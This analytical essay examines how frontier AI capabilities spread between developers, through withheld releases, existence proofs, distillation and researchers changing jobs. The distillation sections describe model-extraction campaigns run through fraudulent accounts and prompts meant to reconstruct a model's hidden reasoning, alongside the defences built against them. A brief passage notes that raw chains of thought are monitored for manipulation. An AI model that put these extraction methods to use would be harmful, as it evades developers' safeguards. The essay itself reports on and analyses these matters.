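Buck reached his 2.5-month estimate by considering three kinds of inside information. He thinks the most important is how companies train models to behave safely and how they react to signs of trouble. Early knowledge of capabilities comes second, though he thinks employees now gain little from it because companies release models quickly. He ranks technique last, partly because open-weight models reveal much about how developers train models, and partly because he thinks most technical secrets have little bearing on safety. He does not give a number of months for each kind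 or a rule for combining them, so 2.5 is an overall judgment. He says he is not very sure of the estimate and would like someone to run a proper survey.

The estimate has several weaknesses as a measure of one company's lead over another. Buck is a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and sometimes leaks, so a job inside a company would teach him less than it would teach most people. He also weighs information by its use for safety and ranks technique last, while a rival would care far more about technique. The employee in his thought experiment learns the secrets of only one company and hears about the others from outside, as Buck does now.

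Some readers of Buck's post thought he had underestimated insiders' advantage. One believed that companies had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that much more information passed between companies than from companies to open-source developers. If so, employees could be well over 2.5 months ahead of the public while their company had a much smaller lead over its closest rivals. Another argued that learning the results is worth less than being able to run experiments inside the company.

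The 2.5-month estimate is closer to the average time developers withhold a capability than to their true lead over rivals, and the known cases fall on both sides of it. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results after six weeks of internal use, while OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining. Buck also warns that a month of inside information will be worth more when progress is faster.

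### What shortens the wait and what lengthens it

Competition is the main reason for developers to release quickly. Rearranging the identity for the true lead shows what waiting costs:

**measured lag = true lead − leader's withheld period + rival's withheld period**

The measured lag is also how long the leader has the market to itself. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it and still had almost a year without an equal after release. Since o1, the first closed rival has typically caught up three to four months after a leading model's release. A leader that had waited seven months longer would have released its model three or four months after its rival. Buck concludes that OpenAI probably can't hold a leading model that long anymore without losing its lead.

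Participants in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected AI capabilities to spread because of commercial pressure, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting about them. But a company can boast about a model without releasing it. OpenAI announced its mathematical results, and Anthropic announced its bound on the zeros, while the models were still private. Such announcements can impress investors and recruits, though they also show rivals what is possible. Hindustan Times quoted Alpöge as writing that OpenAI's earlier mathematical work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

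Safety concerns have briefly delayed some general releases and prevented others. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations first and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, and Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

Companies would have other reasons to hold models back even if safeguards improved. AI Frontiers suggests that a company may not want to sell competitors the tools that speed up its own research, and gives the example of a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and reserves for its staff. One of the interviewed researchers thought a company might keep its largest model private because it was expensive to run and rivals could distil it.

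None of these reasons stops a rival from releasing its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 despite Anthropic's caution, and a developer that delays a model for safety may let a less cautious competitor sell an equal one first. The Mythos case suggests that competition limits how long a private lead lasts, even when a developer chooses its release date for safety reasons. If OpenAI had also withheld GPT-5.5, the public would have needed a tester with access to both companies' unreleased models to learn that Anthropic no longer had the only model this capable. AISI is close to being such a tester, since it tested Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer version.

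## What do papers, announcements and released products give away?

OpenAI had a model equal to Mythos Preview almost ready before Anthropic published anything about it. Rivals are usually in a weaker position and start from whatever the leader makes public, which may be benchmark scores, a research paper, or a product they can query as often as they like. Scores help them least, and a product often helps them most because they can train on its answers.

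### Knowing that it works

An existence proof shows that something works without showing how it is done. It can lead a rival firm to start a project, as o1's scores probably did at some firms in the autumn of 2024, or to continue one after its first failures.

A failed experiment is hard to interpret because the idea may be wrong, or it may be right and the model too small, the settings poor or the code faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gives an idea a 50% chance of being sound and each serious attempt at a sound idea a 30% chance of succeeding. After n failures, Bayes' rule (the standard way to update a belief on new evidence) puts the chance that the idea is sound at 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.5 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.5). A second team that has seen a rival succeed knows the idea is sound, so it blames its failures on its own execution.

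| Failed attempts | First team's belief that the idea is sound | First team's chance on the next attempt | Second team's chance on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 12.4% | 30% |
| 2 | 33% | 9.9% | 30% |
| 3 | 26% | 7.7% | 30% |

A research director who wants at least a 10% chance of success would close the first project after two failures. A project that stops there fails about half the time even if the idea is sound. The second team has no reason to stop, and it would succeed within ten attempts 97% of the time.

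DeepSeek's early reinforcement-learning runs on small models failed, but it carried on with larger ones. Its paper does not date those failures, so outsiders can't tell whether o1's example encouraged the team to continue.

The table overstates the value of an existence proof, because an announcement proves that a rival reached a goal, but the rival may have used a different method from the one the team is trying. An existence proof is much more useful with a reliable hint about the method.

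### What outsiders could work out about o1

The o1 announcement contained several hints besides the use of large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote that the training was highly data-efficient and that the limits on scaling it differed substantially from those of pretraining. It also published two plots showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with training compute and with the compute used to answer.

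The announcement also included some of o1-preview's chains of thought, although customers would see only summaries. The model proposes one rule after another for a cipher, often beginning with "Alternatively", and interrupts itself with "Wait" in a chemistry problem. There were far too few samples to train on, but they showed rivals the habit of reconsidering that DeepSeek later reported in R1-Zero, so rivals knew what to look for.

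Outsiders then tried to work out the method. Sasha Rush, a professor who lectured on the question, sorted the possibilities into four groups. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* discussed them in December 2024.

| Candidate | How the model would learn or work | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | It writes many answers, and training favors those that a checker marks correct | R1 drew level with o1 in mathematics largely this way |
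| Process rewards | A second model scores each step of the working | DeepSeek tried it and could not reliably define a step |
| Search | It explores a tree of partial answers, much as AlphaGo explored moves | DeepSeek tried it without success |
| Learning to correct | It practises on working that contains a mistake and then the repair | R1-Zero picked up the habit without such practice |

The newsletter's author had at first guessed that OpenAI used process rewards in training and a shallow search when answering, with a checker judging each step. He had taken OpenAI's statements and its employees' remarks at face value. There had been talk of "self-play" in Q*, and Noam Brown was known for leading work on search. The plot of accuracy against thinking time also suggested search, because it seemed to require a way to set how much compute the model spent on an answer, and a developer can do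 that by making the search tree wider or narrower.

In December he showed that the plot could be made without a setting that controls how long the model thinks. When a model answers each exam question many times, some answers happen to be short and others long. Grouping the answers by length and plotting the share of correct answers in each group against length gives a curve of accuracy against thinking time, from a model that writes one chain of thought at its own pace.

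Other clues in the announcement fitted this simpler reading. OpenAI reported separate scores for o1 with a single sample per problem (74%), with a vote among 64 samples (83%) and with a learned scoring function picking from 1,000 samples (93%). It also described a selection procedure that raised o1's score in a programming contest from 156 points to 213. If o1 had already been choosing among many candidates internally, it would have been odd to present selection as an extra. One reader of the newsletter had reached this view in September, partly because each printed sample read as a single line of thought, but he dropped it because of the newsletter's early posts.

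o1's uneven gains were also a clue to its training data. On graduate-level science questions, it beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some writing tasks. Training on problems with checkable answers would produce roughly this pattern, though the smaller gain in biology may instead be because biology depends more on memorised facts.

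Judging by R1, the December reconstruction got the main idea right, that o1 learned from rewards for verifiable answers. Its author also guessed that when o1 went wrong in training, OpenAI had other models find the faulty step and suggest how to continue. R1-Zero was later trained without such help, which showed that it isn't necessary, but outsiders can't say whether o1 had it because OpenAI has not published o1's method.

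He also had evidence from his own team, which had once left a similar kind of training running longer than was useful and seen its model begin to write phrases like "wait, let me check that". Outsiders who could run experiments were much better placed than those who could only read. By the time he published, though, DeepSeek had previewed R1-Lite. Companies could test the simplest candidate in their own laboratories while the public discussion was still about search.

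He called the talk of search deliberate misdirection, at least in his title. There is little evidence of intent, since the stories about Q* came largely from leaks and outsiders' guesses. Whatever OpenAI intended, a vague announcement can waste rivals' time as well as save it.

### The retreat from publishing

Research papers used to spare rivals this kind of guesswork. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the model's training settings. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, based the settings for its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on them because searching for better ones would have cost too much.

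Google and OpenAI restricted publication of their AI research in 2023. Google decided that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in products, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fox Business in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google did this partly out of worry that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The Post cited people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the change. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, so the rule made the release of a large amount of research depend on its product schedule.

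OpenAI's website listed 161 papers going back to 2016. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely. He cited safety, saying he expected AI to become so powerful that within a few years everyone would consider openness unwise. Withholding research would also protect OpenAI's commercial advantage, so it is difficult to tell how much each motive contributed.

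A rule like Google's prevents rivals from learning about a technique from papers before the product exists. The technique therefore stays private for at least as long as the product is withheld, but not permanently. OpenAI went further with o1 and sold the product without publishing the method.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 disclosed far more than OpenAI's announcement had. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Such papers help American firms as well as Chinese ones. Researchers also get credit for publishing, so a ban on it makes it harder for a company to recruit them.

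### How distillation works

A developer that publishes nothing about a product still has to let customers use it, and a customer can train another model on what comes back. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the copier can aim at particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Distillation usually goes like this:

1. The copier writes or collects a large set of tasks in the area it wants to improve, such as programming.
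2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers, with the written working if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to predict the saved text word by word.
5. It may then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on its own attempts.

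In its original 2015 form, distillation trained a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible output. These hold more information than the single output the teacher chooses. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that customers can't do this with a commercial model because the interface doesn't show them enough of the probabilities. They get text, so what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data.

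A first attempt at distilling a released model can take little time and material. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the paper. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

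A released model can also supply the rewards for another model's reinforcement learning. Some of the requests that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards.

Distillation needs the teacher's outputs, so it cannot begin before r₁ in the formula for the true lead, the date on which the leader first lets outsiders use the model. It therefore cannot shorten the withheld period, but it can begin almost immediately after r₁. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

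Rivals can sometimes learn from a model that was never released. Interconnects notes that leading developers keep some models only to generate training data for the models they sell. A rival that distils the product therefore indirectly picks up some of the private model's behavior. A developer may also publish a model's outputs without releasing the model, as OpenAI did with its mathematical manuscripts. Anyone can train on those, but there are only about 700, and they contain finished proofs without the working that made s1's 1,000 examples so effective.

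### The allegations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It said the three companies had targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It described this evidence but did not publish it, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue that Chinese progress depended partly on American models and so did not show that export controls on chips had failed.

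Later counts were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists figures from Anthropic's September report, which attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average for each.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Per day |
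|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none reported | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
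| MiniMax | over 13 million | not listed | | |

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter's claim that Chinese developers had moved on from extracting chains of thought to longer processes that combine generated data, cleaning and further training. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). By then, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) had issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies dated the practice to at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’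 Siphoned AI Models* (2026).

Most of the replies came from the Chinese government. The commerce ministry said that the claims were groundless, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate against any sanctions, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Beijing had made the same accusation against US companies in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The accused Chinese companies said less. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's, as Liu (2026) noted for CNN in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*.

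Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several independent researchers said in July there was no evidence for American claims that Moonshot had built the model through distillation. Some pointed to its technical innovations. The word "theft" also overstates the legal case. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict it. American developers also face accusations that they trained on other people's work without permission.

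DeepSeek made its most specific denial to Nature's referees, telling them that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Sun found this "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", although DeepSeek had not published its training data. The denial has little bearing on the later dispute, because it concerns OpenAI's models and a system finished by January 2025, whereas Anthropic's figures concern Claude and the summer of 2026.

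### Hiding the working

OpenAI showed customers a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw chain of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation. To do that, it had to leave the reasoning free of rules about what to say to users, and it did not want users to read the unfiltered result. Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning, which Muennighoff and colleagues used to build s1. Google then hid it, likely because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

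Experiments suggest that the written working is what a copier should want. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on material from three commercial models and tested it on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| What the student trained on | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
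| Working from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Working from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Working from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Training on the full reasoning helped enormously on the easy problems. On the harder ones it added between one and five points over training on the answers alone, perhaps because the student model was too small to learn much from it. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full version, but still a fair amount, so a company that shows only summaries limits what rivals can learn without preventing it. The student had only three billion weights, so its results are a poor guide to what a leading Chinese laboratory could do with the same text.

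Copiers also try to recover hidden reasoning. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These are probably the same measurement, since a tenfold fall is a 90% cut and a hundredfold fall is a 99% cut. It covers reasoning but not ordinary answers, and it can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to notice.

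ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a defence that combines limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage program that detects extraction attempts, and penalties for persistent offenders, such as bans and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic says the detector wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. The company also says it has turned away significant revenue, and EconoTimes reports that some developers had to change their software to keep working with Claude.

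Defences can also damage customers' trust in a company. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it said the model would quietly become less effective for people using it to develop competing models. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and thought it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologised after criticism and made the safeguards visible, but warned that this might make them easier to evade.

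Helen Toner, who testified to the US Senate's judiciary committee in April, argued that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or draw resources away from other threats, such as hacking and disloyal insiders (Toner, 2026). She preferred measures that help against all these threats, such as sharing intelligence about attacks. According to the newsletter Interconnects, probably no one can stop distillation while the best models are on sale to programmers. A developer could offer them only inside its own apps, but the newsletter predicts that no leading laboratory will give up the wider market soon.

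### How much of the lag does distillation remove?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many months distillation saves a rival, because we can observe the rival's current lag but not the lag it would have had without distilling. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

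Losing access to rivals' models for distillation may have only a small effect, because developers now train their best models with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those takes most of the compute, and a teacher model's answers can't replace them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models. He says distilled data mostly gives the student a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. He thinks Chinese laboratories could hire domestic experts to write similar data but prefer distillation because it is far cheaper. If so, losing access to rivals' models would raise their costs more than it slowed them down.

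But the volume of data does seem large enough to matter, at least since the summer. In February, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and put the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens together. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since one stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model that Interconnects' author had worked on, used 20 billion. Interconnects dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek is 80 times larger and covers only two weeks. On the same assumption about tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Some of that traffic may have been ordinary work by Alibaba's large staff, but DeepSeek's use no longer looks negligible.

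More data does not shorten a rival's lag by a fixed number of months. Interconnects reports that training on some teacher models' answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse, so using such answers well is itself a research problem. The data helps most with skills for which a company has no training system of its own. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a partial test of how much distillation helps. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing the model, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking tests, so if Anthropic is right, distillation did not close the gap in that skill.

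Distillation may also fail to take a developer past the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with little compute to gain efficiency: developing better algorithms and data of its own, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). It argues that only the first gives such a developer a chance of overtaking them. Interconnects is less sure, because student models do sometimes surpass their teachers. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, which the newsletter attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

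Anthropic's October safeguards may eventually provide better evidence. If Claude's reasoning has been saving Chinese developers several months, their 2027 models should lag further behind than their 2026 models. But the US tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China again in November, which could lengthen the lag by itself. An unchanged lag would be easier to interpret, since it would suggest that Claude's reasoning had not helped much or that the developers had found another model to distill.

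## What do researchers carry with them when they change employers?

Distillation gives a rival only a model's answers, but researchers who change employers can explain how the model was trained. They remember which settings worked, which ideas wasted a year and how a training run behaves shortly before it fails. Changing employers is legal, and easy in California, so most disputes are about what people take with them.

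### What a leaver may use

People who change jobs may use their general skill and judgement anywhere, along with whatever the field already knows, but not their old employer's trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) describes a trade secret as proprietary information that derives its economic value from remaining secret. A company loses protection if it does not take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it must show that the other side obtained it by improper means. Reverse engineering a product or piecing together public information is not improper, so the outsiders who tried to work out o1's method from OpenAI's announcement were within their rights.

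For someone who worked on a reasoning model before anyone had published the method, the line would probably run like this:

| What the researcher knows | Probable position |
|---|---|
| How reinforcement learning works, and how to find the fault in a bad training run | General skill, free to use |
| That long training on checkable questions pays off | A secret until someone announces or publishes it |
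| An unpublished setting, such as the limit on each training update | A secret, even if the researcher only remembers it |
| That tree search failed | Possibly a secret, but its use is almost impossible to prove |
| Source code and internal documents | A secret, and copying them leaves evidence |

The fourth row, knowledge that a method fails, is the most awkward. American trade-secret law can protect this knowledge, because learning which expensive approaches failed is useful to a competitor. But people cannot forget a failure when they change jobs, and a company that avoids a bad idea leaves no trace of doing so.

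Knowledge gained from trial and error can be worth a lot. The 2022 case studies of GPT-3's spread put the computing cost of its final training run at about $12 million, and the cost including trial and error at about $49 million. Both figures are rough, with a range of $15 million to $130 million for the total. If they are right, about three quarters of the money went on trial and error. Someone who had watched those trials could have saved a new employer much of that $37 million, but none of the $12 million for the final run. An industry researcher told the studies' author that a team learning from scratch might spend ten times as much computing on investigation as on the final run.

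A well-informed hire can also keep a team from abandoning a sound idea. In the invented example of two teams trying the same idea, the team that did not know whether it was sound gave up after two failures. A colleague who had seen the idea work elsewhere would have told that team to look for the fault in its own code. The colleague would also know which method produced the result, which a published score does not show.

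### Notice periods and the age of what people know

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, voids almost all non-compete agreements, which bar departing employees from joining a competitor for a time. A researcher can therefore leave one developer and start at another within days. Since 2024 the state has applied the same rule to non-competes signed elsewhere. Its courts also don't let a company block a move solely by arguing that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets.

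Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, is stricter. Its courts will enforce restrictions on departing employees if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Employers there also use "garden leave", a notice period in which staff receive full pay but do no work and cannot start a new job.

Garden leave works by letting a researcher's knowledge go out of date. The table shows how many months the new employer's techniques still lag behind the old employer's when the hire starts. It assumes that the hire knows everything the old employer knew on their last day of work, that the new employer can use all of it at once, and that the gap would otherwise stay the same.

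| Rival's gap before the hire | No leave | 6 months' leave | 12 months' leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 months | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 18 months | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Six months of leave makes a new hire's technical knowledge useless to a rival that is only three months behind, but it protects the old employer much less against a company that is far behind. At the average rate of past algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. A rival 18 months behind therefore needs 4.8 times the leader's compute, and hiring someone with six-month-old knowledge would cut that to 1.7 times.

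Real hires bring less than this, since nobody knows everything or can pass on all they know in a day. Still, the companies with the most to gain from hiring a rival's staff are rich ones that have fallen well behind.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Californian employers cannot enforce non-compete agreements, so they rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret suits. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, unlawfully accessing computer data and committing fraud. xAI alleged that Li had admitted stealing secrets to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential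 information, including source code, to their new jobs.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but alleged no facts showing that OpenAI persuaded them to steal or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there.

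The ruling followed established precedent. Mondaq's *xAI v OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* cites *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), in which a California court held that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. Federal courts in the western states have likewise refused to infer that someone used a trade secret just because they moved to a similar job at a competitor.

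xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, did not get them, and filed a new version in March. It now alleged that OpenAI had encouraged Li to talk about his previous work. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend it, and called further attempts "futile". She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers even knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking about past projects and working out where an engineer would fit best were, in her view, routine parts of hiring. A different ruling, she wrote, could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

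That makes sense as a rule for hiring, but it also lets techniques spread easily. An idea that fits in a sentence can pass from one company to another in this sort of conversation, without anyone sharing files or asking for secrets. Lin found that xAI had described at most the passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. A developer that asks ordinary questions and is careful about documents therefore runs little legal risk.

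xAI has appealed, arguing in its opening brief that Lin set "an impossibly high bar" for trade-secret claims and gave too little weight to supporting allegations from former xAI employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by late November. OpenAI asked for about $1 million in legal fees, but Lin refused on 30 September, ruling that the allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. (SpaceXAI is xAI's newer name.) The suit against Li does not depend on anything OpenAI did, so an engineer who copies files can still face serious trouble even if the new employer does not.

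If the appeal succeeds, xAI will then have the harder task of proving that OpenAI used what Li allegedly took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, asks how xAI could have proved this. Two quite different training methods can produce models that behave alike, so xAI would need OpenAI's code and experiment records. Even those might show only that OpenAI's engineers reached a similar answer, and the engineers could say, perhaps truthfully, that they had thought of it themselves.

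AI tools could also reduce what trade-secret law protects. Information that others can easily obtain does not count as secret, and trade-secret lawyers told Bloomberg Law that AI will make more information easy to obtain. One of them, Avery Williams, said a company would struggle to call something a secret if a lone programmer could rediscover it with a commercial chatbot, but would have a stronger claim if that took a team of scientists with a specially adapted model.

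### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of a stronger claim, though it concerns consumer hardware and not AI training. Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, along with Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who had spent 24 years at Apple, and Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer. It accused Tan of telling Apple staff who were interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions, and Liu of keeping his Apple laptop after leaving and using it to download confidential documents. Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, reports that Apple also claims OpenAI employees got into Apple's shared network through a previously unknown flaw in its login system.

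OpenAI denies wrongdoing, but Apple's case got much further than xAI's, which had described job interviews and guessed at the rest. Apple described specific acts by a senior OpenAI executive. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against OpenAI. OpenAI then agreed not to use the information that Apple says was stolen. Apple calls this an order, while Larson's report describes it as voluntary.

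OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets, pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI, and using employment agreements to "trap" departing staff, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Both companies say at least 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. The trial should start on 19 July 2027, and by then the devices in dispute may be on sale or out of date.

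### The people who built GPT-3

If staff can carry a capability with them, the effect should be clearest when a whole group leaves together. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and several of them had helped to build GPT-3. One person discussing the 2022 case studies on an online forum guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally in mid-2021, about six months after it was founded, but gave no test results to support this.

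| Developer | Link to GPT-3's builders | Result | Months after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | None known | Gopher, a better model | 7 |
| Anthropic | Founded by some of them | Matched it in-house, on one guess | About 13 |
| Meta | None known | OPT-175B, a deliberate copy | 23 |
| EleutherAI | None known | GPT-NeoX-20B, clearly weaker | Never matched it with this model |

DeepMind matched GPT-3 faster than Anthropic did, so rivals did not need GPT-3's builders to catch up. But DeepMind was a large laboratory with its own research on language models, while Anthropic had to start by hiring people and finding computers. If Anthropic built a GPT-3 equivalent within six months of its founding, that would be quick. Meta needed 23 months with far greater resources, although it may not have been trying for most of that time. The case studies describe Meta's model, OPT-175B,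 as equal to GPT-3 on the benchmarks used to test both but very likely significantly worse overall.

The founders probably brought more skill than secrets. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings in 2020. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the design was simple and worked without precisely tuned settings, and that the hard part was the engineering needed to spread one model over many chips. People who have done that once can do it again faster, and no court would bar them from using that skill.

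The head start seems to have faded with the next generation of models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before it trained GPT-4, and Anthropic took almost a year to match that model, though no rival was faster. By then the founders had been gone for more than three years, so their knowledge of OpenAI's old methods can't explain much of how quickly Anthropic caught up, and Anthropic's own later research is the likelier reason.

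Anthropic's case also shows how release dates can hide the spread of a capability. The company first released its Claude models to the public in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3's publication. If the forum guess is right, it had by then had a GPT-3 equivalent for around 20 months.

### Meta and the people who built o1

OpenAI's published list of o1 contributors shows how many people could have carried parts of the technique away. The list names 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, 47 core contributors and more than 90 others, besides the leaders and the safety teams. One of the 21 is Ilya Sutskever, who knew at least the early work. He left OpenAI in May 2024, four months before the release of o1-preview, and started a company. His company was not among those that released reasoning models that autumn, but he may have chosen to work on something else.

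In mid-2025 Meta hired several of the people on OpenAI's list. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out about nine months later, in April 2026. It was the first Meta model to match o1 on the ECI, 15.7 months after o1's release. Moonshot and Z.ai had matched o1 several months before Meta did, and neither is known to have employed anyone who worked on o1.

Meta's slow progress before the hires came suggests that it would have done worse without them, though a proper judgment would require knowing how it would have done. They arrived when o1 was already seven months old, so they were there for only the last nine months of the time Meta took to match it. They may have reached o1's level in less than nine months, since Meta may have had a model that good in-house well before April.

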